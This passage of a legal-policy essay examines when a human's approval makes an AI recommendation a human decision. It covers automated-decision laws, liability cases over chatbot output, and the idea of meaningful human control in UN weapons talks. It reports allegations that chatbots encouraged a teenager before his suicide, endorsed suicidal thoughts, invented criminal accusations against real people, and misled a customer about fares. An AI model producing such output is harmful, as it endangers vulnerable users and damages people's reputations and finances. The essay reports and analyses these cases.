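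The reform may matter less for advisory systems than one would expect from the debate over it. The Commission's text and a June draft from the Council of the EU (2026) both keep the phrase "based solely on automated processing". They would affect when an organisation may automate a decision, but would not change how the law distinguishes advice from a decision.

### A letter that nobody decided to send

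The Australian Taxation Office once defended itself by arguing that no human had made a decision. In December 2014 it sent a letter to Mr Pintarich, who owed income tax and interest, saying that a lump sum of about A$839,000, paid by the end of January, would clear the debt, including the interest. He borrowed the money and paid. The tax office then told him that he still owed interest. An officer had typed details into a system that generated letters from a template, and had not checked the letter before it went out.

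In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision normally involves both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion that the officer had never reached, so it was not a decision and did not bind the tax office. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation, and that an agency should not be able to disown a letter that any reader would take for its decision.

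The benefits officer satisfies the majority's test if she reads a recommendation, agrees with it and clicks "approve", even if she thinks about it only briefly. If she approves a whole batch unread, arguably nobody made a decision. That could help a claimant who has lost her payments, since the office may have needed a valid decision to stop them, but it would hurt a claimant who had relied on a letter promising that her payments would continue.

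The absence of human judgment therefore led the two courts to almost opposite results. It gave the person affected extra protection in SCHUFA, but in *Pintarich* it meant the agency was not bound by its own letter. Legislators can prevent the Australian result by stating in advance whose decision a computer's output is. Australia's Migration Act, for example, treats certain computer decisions as the minister's own.

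### A score that may inform a sentence

American courts have faced the question in criminal sentencing, where a judge always makes the final decision. Eric Loomis was charged in Wisconsin over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to the lesser offences of fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, which rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the assessment when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the assessment violated his right to due process, partly because the developer kept its method secret.

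The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It held that a judge may consider a risk score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also may not be the "determinative" factor in deciding whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Reports containing the scores must warn judges about the scores' limits, for instance that they describe groups and cannot identify which individuals will reoffend. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote in a concurring opinion that judges may consider a score but may not rely on it.

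"Determinative" is close to the "determining role" in SCHUFA, but the two courts used different evidence. The Court of Justice looked at what banks generally did with low scores, while the Wisconsin court looked at one judge's reasons for one sentence. The judge had said that the scores only corroborated his other findings and that he would have imposed the same sentence without them. A judge can say this sincerely and be mistaken, because people are poor at knowing what influenced them.

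Under the Wisconsin approach, the benefits officer would pass easily. She could give independent reasons for each decision to stop benefits, and a court reviewing one decision at a time would not see that she agreed with 98% of the AI's recommendations unless someone compared her cases.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

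This wording focuses on what the officer did. Her approval would probably not be meaningful if she had two minutes per case and only the information the system had used, whatever her acceptance rate. It probably would be if she could open other files, phone claimants and refuse without having to justify herself, even if she accepted 98% of recommendations. DWP's practice of hiding the risk score from its employees is a good way to pass this test.

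Whether the officer's review was more than nominal now matters less than it does in the EU. The Act dropped the general prohibition on solely automated decisions and restricts them mainly when they use sensitive data, such as health records. In other cases, an organisation may fully automate a decision if it tells people about the decision, lets them comment on it and contest it, and has a person intervene when they ask. A finding that the officer's review was nominal would give most claimants new procedural rights without making the system unlawful. Claimants whose benefits depend on their health would gain more, because decisions about them use sensitive data.

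### Three American thresholds

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, and state and city laws differ on which AI recommendations they cover. Colorado began with a broad test in its 2024 AI law, which covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or an essential government service. A factor was substantial if it came from an AI system, assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome. The definition expressly included a recommendation used as a basis for the decision. The benefits system would have qualified, and so would a system whose recommendations the officer rejected half the time.

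That law never took effect. Colorado postponed it to the end of June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law due to apply from January 2027. The new law still depends on influence, since it covers technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. Advice that an officer follows 98 times in 100 would be hard to describe as immaterial. The office's best argument would be that she reached the same conclusions independently, and it would need records to support that.

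California's privacy regulator also narrowed its test, but before its rules were final. An early version covered technology that "substantially facilitated" human decisions, for instance by supplying a key factor. After objections from businesses and the governor, the regulator limited the final version to technology that uses personal information to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. A business substantially replaces a human if it uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply.

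The Californian rules bind businesses, not public agencies, so suppose a lender has an employee with the same 98% acceptance rate. If she does all three things, the rules don't cover the system, and applicants have no right under them to notice, an explanation or a chance to opt out. If she skips the analysis, the rules apply. The acceptance rate doesn't show which she did. The lender is the first to judge this, and an applicant who received no notice has little reason to suspect that the judgement was wrong.

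New York City's Local Law 144 leaves employers to judge whether it covers their use of a tool. Since July 2023, employers in the city who use an automated tool to "substantially assist or replace" discretion in hiring or promotion must have it independently audited for bias each year and publish a summary. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that description only if the employer relies on its score or recommendation alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. A recruiter who follows a tool's advice 98% of the time can fall outside all three conditions if her employer's policy gives the tool the same weight as the interview.

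In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have concluded that theirs fell outside the definition. Outsiders cannot tell these employers from the ones that ignored the law, which is what the paper's title refers to. The official checks were not much better. In 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

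### Why nominal review pays

If legal duties apply only when no human is involved, an organisation can avoid them by adding one. Suppose a company would have to give notice, explanations and appeals for 1,000 automated decisions a month. An employee who spends 30 seconds on each can approve them all in a little over eight hours, for roughly one day's pay. If she spent half an hour on each, the work would take 500 hours, or about three full-time employees. Both arrangements put a human in the process, so unless someone checks how she works, the people affected may get neither a real review nor the safeguards that would have applied without her.

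Thresholds of this kind can also exempt the more harmful system, because human involvement is a reasonable sign that someone might catch errors but a poor measure of how many remain. A fully automated system that is wrong about one person in 1,000 is subject to every duty. A system that is wrong about 100 in 1,000 is subject to none if an employee reviews its output and catches 20 of the mistakes, even though 80 remain.

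One argument for thresholds is that the law needs a limit somewhere. Officials and managers use software in nearly every decision, so a rule covering any software that assisted them would reach spreadsheets and search engines. This is a good argument for having a threshold, but not for tying it to human involvement, because a test based on the software's influence, such as Colorado's, also excludes trivial uses.

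They can also point out that current tests already exclude the employee with 30 seconds. The European guidelines, the British Act and California's three requirements all require more than a click, and in the Uber case a court examined the company's description and rejected it. Nominal review therefore does not satisfy the better tests, but those tests are hard to enforce. The Uber drivers knew that they had lost their accounts and went to court to find out why. A job applicant who hears nothing, or a claimant who receives a letter signed by an officer, may never learn that there was a recommendation to challenge.

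The most persuasive defence of a threshold that exempts genuine review is that it gives organisations a reason to employ reviewers and to give them time. If a company owes the same duties with or without a reviewer, it has less reason to pay for one. If the benefits officer were dismissed, up to 20 people a month would lose the payments that she now saves. But the other 80 people, whom her review has failed, would benefit from the notice and appeal that an exempt organisation would not have to provide.

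Legislators can impose duties according to what a system is used for and how much it affects the result, and require proper human review as one of those duties. The EU's AI Act largely does this. It classes software that assesses eligibility for public benefits as high-risk even if an official approves each result, and its Article 14 requires human oversight of such systems. According to Barczentewicz, the EU's agreed changes postpone the obligations for this class to December 2027. Broad duties are expensive, and governments find it hard to keep them in place. Colorado, for example, abandoned its first threshold before any company had to comply with it.

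## Whether model output is speech, a product or professional advice

Rules on automated decisions mostly give people notice, explanations and appeals, and seldom settle whether the company behind a wrong recommendation must pay for the harm. In the United States, that can depend on whether a court treats the output as speech, a product or professional advice. Suppose a benefits officer's screen shows "Stop payment: claimant has moved abroad", but the claimant has not moved. If the message is speech, the company can invoke the constitutional protection of free expression. If it comes from a product, the company may be liable for a defect even if it took care. If it is professional advice, the test is whether the adviser showed the skill of a competent member of the profession, but a model has no licence and belongs to no profession.

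### The mushroom book and the flight chart

American courts were distinguishing speech from products long before chatbots. Two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable. The court reasoned that product liability law did not cover the ideas in a book and that a publisher had no duty to check them, because the threat of such lawsuits could deter people from publishing. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, by comparing a chart to a compass and the book to a text about how to use one.

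This comparison is awkward for companies that call their systems tools, because in doing so they liken the systems to the chart. The benefits officer uses each entry in a list of 1,000 names to decide whether to stop a payment, and does not read the list for its ideas. Calling the list a tool may help to show that she made the decision, but it also strengthens the case for applying product liability law to the contractor.

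### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app for conversing with simulated characters, in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, says he became addicted to it within months. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with one of the characters. Garcia sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google. Google had supplied computing services, and Garcia alleged that the underlying model originated there.

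In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed, though at that stage it had to assume her allegations were true. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output because users had a right to receive it. Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the app to video games and social media without explaining the similarity. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas, for instance through plot and dialogue.

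Judge Conway relied on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett of the Supreme Court. Barrett reasoned that if a platform writes an algorithm to remove posts that favour a certain position, the algorithm carries out the platform's expressive choice. If the owners instead ask an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful", she thought it less clear that any human has chosen to exclude a particular view. Judge Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to the second situation.

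The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, finds this baffling, since words strung together are speech by definition. He thinks the court could reasonably have asked who was speaking. The defendants avoided that question by relying on listeners' rights, so they could still deny in a defamation case that they were the publisher. The free-speech group FIRE offered an answer in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), arguing that developers' expressive choices shape what a model produces. This argument is convincing for a tone or viewpoint that developers chose, but much less so for an error they neither wanted nor foresaw.

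The court also had to decide whether product law applied. It separated the app from the ideas expressed in it, as another Florida court had done in a case about a Lyft driver who hit someone while allegedly distracted by the company's app. Garcia could therefore sue over missing age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters designed to imitate human mannerisms, but not over the ideas in the conversations. Goldman calls this distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He has a point about the mannerisms, which are both design and content, but a court can assess a missing age check without reading any conversation.

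A recommendation system also has both kinds of fault. A screen that hides the date of the claimant's records has a design defect, while the sentence "claimant has moved abroad" looks more like expression. The error rate is harder to classify, but it seems reasonable to treat it as a matter of design because it is a property of the whole system, not of any one sentence.

The order remains one trial judge's provisional view because the case ended before a higher court could review it. Garcia and the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). CNN's Clare Duffy reported that the defendants had also settled four similar cases and that the terms were not immediately available.

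Other plaintiffs have adopted the product theory. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a California court ordered joint handling of twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The order does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. The speech defence is also still in dispute. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers a case brought by a woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it.

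A ruling about social media may be more relevant to recommendations. In August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block a state law restricting algorithmic feeds for children. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that the judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what a user will find interesting are not protected speech. Software that ranks benefit claims by the probability of fraud is more like such a feed than like a chatbot, although a feed ranks other people's posts and the fraud software produces a new claim about someone.

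### False statements about other people

Garcia's son used the system that she blames for his death, but a person harmed by a recommendation has often never seen it. Defamation law deals with a similar situation, in which one party's false statement to another damages a third person's reputation.

*Walters v. OpenAI* arose after the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real complaint in a lawsuit about firearms. After several failed attempts, he got a summary that falsely said the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) describes three independent grounds for the ruling: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not proved that OpenAI was at fault, and he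 had no damages to recover.

Warnings mattered to the result. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes the judge's finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl about inaccurate output. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) notes that Walters also failed to show that Riehl had believed the summary. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reads the ruling as rejecting liability for every false output merely because a developer's model is known to produce some. But the case was easy for OpenAI because Riehl, the only reader of the summary, had reason to doubt it, could open the complaint himself and did not act on the falsehood, whereas the benefits officer acts on the recommendations she approves.

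A Delaware court was less receptive to warnings in July 2026. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 statements from its AI tools, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google argued that its accuracy warnings meant no reasonable person would rely on the statements. Judge Meghan Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google*, refused to dismiss the case on that basis because she had no evidence of what the warnings said, how prominent they were or who had seen them. The Georgia court had ruled only after both sides had gathered evidence.

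Starbuck also alleges that he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the 22 statements appeared. If the letters identified the same falsehoods, this is a serious allegation, because a general warning that output may be wrong is not an adequate response to a specific complaint about false statements. Other parts of his case look weaker. A Google chatbot's output said that it had given falsehoods about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Judge Adams accepted for now that this might be true, but a system that invents criminal records can also invent a user count. She had to ask only whether Starbuck could succeed. As a public figure, he must eventually prove that the responsible people at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

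The person named in a recommendation is usually not a public figure, which affects what they must prove if they sue over a falsehood. In 1985 the US Supreme Court upheld damages against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which had told five subscribers that a building contractor was bankrupt. A 17-year-old employee of the agency had confused the contractor with one of its former workers. The agency's report was speech, but it concerned a private matter and went to only a few customers, so the contractor did not have to prove that the agency knew the report was false or was reckless about its truth. A confidential message to a benefits office that someone is committing fraud is much like that report. Even if a court calls an AI recommendation speech, its developer may still have to pay for a falsehood in it.

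### Section 230

Internet companies often avoid such cases through Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This 1996 law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. It protects a forum from being sued over its users' posts, but not over content the forum helped create.

Most of the experts quoted on the subject think that Section 230 does not protect chatbot output. In the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations*, law professor Ryan Calo says this is because OpenAI is the publisher of what ChatGPT produces. Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer also reject Section 230 protection for generated content in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). Google did not include Section 230 among its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case.

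A company could reply that its model works from text that other people wrote. This is a fair defence if the software accurately quotes a defamatory article, since the victim can sue the article's author, but not if the model invented the accusation. Starbuck alleges that even the sources cited in the output were fabricated, which would leave no other author to sue. The reply also conflicts with FIRE's argument about free speech. The more a developer's choices shape the output, the stronger the developer's claim to be a speaker, but the harder it is to attribute the words to someone else.

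Section 230 is also less useful than it was, at least in the western states. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for that region, held that the law can be a defence to liability but does not make a company immune from suit. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that the court therefore had no jurisdiction to hear Meta's appeal before trial. In the Techdirt post *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, Mike Masnick (2026) objects that the law's main value was in ending bad cases early. An AI company with a plausible Section 230 defence could still ask a trial judge to dismiss the case, but if the judge refused, the company might have to go through a trial before appealing.

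### Advice from something without a licence

A doctor who gives careless advice can be sued for malpractice and lose her licence. Neither can happen to a chatbot, and its developer is usually not licensed to practise medicine or law. But a business can be liable for giving information carelessly even if it doesn't belong to a profession.

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for flights and consulted the chatbot on Air Canada's website, which indicated that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused him the refund. It admitted that the chatbot's answer contained "misleading words", according to Business Law Today, but argued that he could have found the correct information elsewhere on the site.

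The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, reports that he received C$650.88 in damages. The claim was negligent misrepresentation, which, according to the law firm Lerners, required a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reliance by the customer and a resulting loss. None of these elements depends on a licence. The tribunal said Air Canada had in effect suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". It treated the chatbot as just a part of the airline's website, in a passage that Low (2024) highlights in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*.

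The ruling does not bind other courts, and the academic lawyer Steve Hedley (2024), in a post also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, thought its analysis rather superficial. Even so, its reasoning is hard to fault when a company gives customers information about its own prices. It is harder to extend to a general-purpose chatbot. A Florida pastor is testing that extension in a California lawsuit, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

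Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, argue that people who consult a language model feel as though they have a counsellor, although no one is straightforwardly answerable for the advice. They may be right about the experience, but the law can hold a business responsible for supplying the advice even if no person wrote it. A company takes on a further risk when it presents its software as a professional. Garcia's complaint described characters labelled as psychologists and therapists, and the court let her claim of deceptive trade practices proceed. Goldman considers those labels part of the game, which is plausible for adults who know the app but less so for a distressed 14-year-old.

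The claimant in the invented benefits office has a weaker case than Moffatt because his claim required reliance, and the office relied on the contractor's recommendation but she did not. Product liability law would probably not help her either, because American courts generally do not apply it to purely financial losses. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product but also excludes those losses. Her best option may be a claim against the office.

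### The expert in between

Two American medical doctrines shift duties from the seller to a human expert. Under one of them, the learned intermediary rule, which most states accept, the maker of a prescription drug can meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of the patient. The doctor knows the patient's history and can weigh the drug's risks against its benefits. If the doctor received an adequate warning and did not pass it on, the patient may have a claim against the doctor but not against the manufacturer for failing to warn. The rule does not excuse a defect in the drug itself. Courts also apply it to medical devices, so a company selling diagnostic software to hospitals has an obvious argument that the rule covers its software too.

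The rule's exceptions are just as relevant to AI. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man contracted polio after receiving a vaccine at a mass clinic, where no doctor had considered whether he needed it. The court held that the manufacturer was responsible for making sure recipients were warned. In 1999, New Jersey's highest court made another exception for companies that advertise drugs directly to patients. The rule protects a seller because an expert exercises judgement, so it is not justified when the expert merely hands the product over. An officer who has two minutes for each file is more like the mass clinic's staff than a family doctor.

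The other doctrine exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress created the exemption in 2016. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images, such as mammograms, or certain other signals. It must work with medical information and support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also let her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

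The FDA relaxed its interpretation in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance generally did not exempt software from the device rules if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now does not intend to enforce those rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The clinician must still be able to review the recommendation independently, which requires understanding the inputs, the logic and the evidence.

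This is a better test than whether a human was present, because it covers whether the approver could have known enough to disagree, which the benefits officer usually could not. But the test depends on what the developer intends and makes possible, not on what happens in the hospital. A hospital can buy software that gives good explanations and leave doctors no time to read them. The 2026 change may add to that risk, since a doctor has to choose from a list but can accept a single recommendation without choosing. The exemption removes only the FDA's oversight and does not protect the developer or the doctor from a lawsuit.

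### "For information only"

Suppose the benefits contractor advertises its system as a way to stop improper payments within minutes, and prints "for information only" beneath every recommendation. The strongest argument for giving the disclaimer legal weight is that sellers should be honest about the limits of their systems, and they would have less reason to warn buyers if a warning could never help them in court. Some buyers also have the expertise to judge a warning for themselves.

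Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted, a seller's description of what goods will do can become a binding warranty, and a disclaimer that contradicts the warranty generally has no effect. The office cannot be sure of this protection, because courts disagree about whether online software counts as goods and a careful contract can exclude earlier sales talk. In other areas of law, marketing does not always override a warning either. Walters argued that OpenAI had promoted ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it made things up, but this did not prove that OpenAI had knowingly or recklessly published a falsehood about him.

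A warning is useful if the reader can act on it. The benefits officer would know to check the latest payslip if she read "The data excludes payslips from the past 30 days", but she would not know where to look if she read only "Output may contain errors". The claimants would not see either warning, so it is hard to see why the vague one should reduce what the contractor owes them.

Another possible test is whether the buyer could obey the disclaimer and still get what the seller advertised. If the officer treated every recommendation only as information, she would have to investigate each case herself, which is the work the contractor sold the system as a way to avoid. A court should give little weight to a disclaimer if following it means the buyer loses the benefit it paid for.

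## What human control over a recommendation requires

An officer who has to investigate cases herself needs time, information and some idea of how the system goes wrong, as well as the power to refuse a recommendation. Having enough of these is usually called meaningful human control, which means control substantial enough for a human to be rightly held responsible for what a system brings about. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. It needs some adapting for software that only advises, because a human can already veto that software's recommendations.

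### The phrase and the UN talks

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in a paper on British policy that called for such control over individual attacks. The principle was that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) reports that supporters found "control" more precise than talk of a human "in the loop" and less passive than "judgment". It adds that a human's presence is not enough, because the person may be able to influence only the less important parts of a process, or may press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

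States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Recent drafts have weakened the requirement of human control. A November 2024 draft would have banned the use of lethal autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The ban was missing from the December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), by the GGE on LAWS, the group of governmental experts that ran the talks. In that draft, human judgement and control were still "needed" to comply with the law, but states only "should" ensure them.

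The December draft listed practical measures. A human would assess whether an attack was lawful. The people responsible would have to be able to anticipate the weapon's effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission without a human, and there had to be a way to deactivate it in time. States were also to reduce automation bias "as much as possible".

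At the last session of the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which ended in September 2026, delegates argued about word order, and "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records their reasons. Israel's delegate said that the old order encouraged people to read the phrase as ongoing human control over the weapon's operation. Britain's delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of control, and that human judgment in applying the law is what matters. The ICRC's representative took a position in between, saying that the law requires people to control the effects of each attack but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. In its statement to the same session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons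 Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to put "human" before both "control" and "judgment". Türkiye later stated, according to another United Nations transcript, that the new phrase sets no legal standard beyond existing law.

The dispute looks different when a system only makes recommendations, because the approver already has control but may lack judgment. Britain's emphasis on judgment therefore suits decision support rather well, as long as judgment means an assessment that she had the time and information to make. The draft's references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability would have helped her most, but the experts' final report omits them, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), which blames Russia and the United States, among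 others, for weakening the text.

A review conference in November 2026 had to decide what to do with the report. While it met, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". Russia had already told a preparatory meeting that states should choose their own forms of control, as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that at about two in the morning on 21 November, the last night, the draft text would have had states "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, according to Løvold, states were only to "elaborate" an instrument, and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the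 Associated Press account in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the same outcome. States will work on a possible accord until 2028 and have not committed to binding rules.

Even if the September text had been binding, it would not have covered most recommendations. It characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as one capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". An officer who picks each target is intervening, so that use would fall outside the text if the system could not also act alone. The chair of the talks recorded that the test is a system's capability, whatever the purpose of its design. On that reading, an air-defence battery with an automatic mode would seem to be covered even while its crew approves every shot.

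In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari notes that analytical software in a network of sensors and weapons might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can feed data to one. States might then have to review the software's legality as they would a weapon's. The text could thus cover a target-finding program when its output goes to a drone but not when it goes to a person, even though the program mistakes civilians for fighters equally often in both cases.

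### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats have mostly avoided defining meaningful human control, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give two conditions that any system must satisfy to be under it. They adapt both from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and to the relevant facts. The second, tracing, requires that the system's behaviour can be traced back to "a proper moral understanding" in at least one of the people who design or use it. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, gives a more practical version of tracing, in which at least one person must be able to understand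 what the system can do and also appreciate her own moral responsibility for its behaviour. The required level of understanding is deliberately left open so that the standard can fit different uses.

"System" here includes the people, rules and working conditions around the software. This makes the theory useful for recommendations, because an office can track reasons well even if its software tracks them badly. In the invented benefits office, the relevant reasons include whether the claimant still qualifies, how old the records are, and what will happen to her if the money stops. Software that treats a returned letter as proof that she has moved abroad ignores the possibility of a postal error. An officer with time to telephone the claimant can check what happened. If the officer doesn't have time, the whole system fails the condition, even though a human approved the result.

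Tracing fails in a less obvious way. The officer knows that her approval stops a payment, but she has little idea of how the system goes wrong. An engineer at the contractor may know exactly which records mislead it, but not think of wrongful stops as her concern. Together they have the understanding that tracing requires, but the condition calls for one person to have all of it, and calling the system a tool tends to keep the two kinds of understanding in separate people.

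The office also cannot satisfy tracing just by naming someone as responsible. Kozlovski makes this point about the Uber test car that killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Declaring the safety driver responsible would not have achieved tracing unless she was trained for the role and the car's design made it feasible for her to perform it.

Kozlovski also applies the theory to hiring, with an example borrowed from Baum and colleagues. Herbert, a personnel manager, rejects an applicant called April because his software recommends it. The software is accredited but biased against Black women. Tracking has failed because the recommendation responds to race and gender, which are not reasons to reject an applicant. Even if Herbert takes his role seriously, the accreditation gives him grounds to trust the software, and he cannot see a pattern of discrimination in one application. His employer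 could find the pattern by comparing the results for several hundred applications.

Kozlovski's main argument is that both conditions face a difficulty because the relevant reasons do not always favour one option. Suppose a claimant's file has a gap. The office could stop her payment, continue it while someone investigates, or ask her for a document within two weeks. Sensible officials might disagree because they weigh lost public money against a missed rent payment differently. If the screen shows only "stop payment", the other options have been ruled out before the officer sees the case. The officer will not catch this by looking for errors, because it is not an error. The title of an interview study with physicians expresses this complaint: *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*.

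No human office has ever responded to every relevant reason either, which is a good argument for treating tracking as a matter of degree and comparing the office with what it replaced. Tracing is harder to relax, because if nobody understood both the system's weaknesses and their own part in it, it is difficult to see what "human control" would refer to.

### American judgment and European oversight

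The United States has long preferred "judgment" to "control". Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials told the UN talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that judgment does not require manual control of a weapon but can consist of broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use it.

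The 2023 text of the directive covers some recommendations but not all. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that may find potential targets and point them out to an operator, as long as the operator selects which to engage. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it covers a targeting aid built into a missile battery but apparently not a separate planning platform such as Maven, which recommends strikes but fires nothing. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons generally need no such approval, even if the operator who selects each target knows little about it.

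Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system supplies recommendations for human decisions. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. These rules do not apply to purely military systems, and they will not bind benefits offices until December 2027.

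Article 14 would protect the benefits officer better than anything in the American directive, which was not written for her. But both texts mainly address what a design makes possible, as does the FDA's test for clinical software. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum time for review. "Support" could include time, but a court would have to accept that interpretation.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier make the related objection that the Act requires providers to create awareness of automation bias but does too little about design and working conditions, which also cause it. They seem to be right, because an officer can know about automation bias and still have only 20 seconds to review each file.

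### Whether approvers can check

All these standards rely on a person's ability to recognise a bad recommendation. Experiments on this ability have had discouraging results, though they do not all test the same thing.

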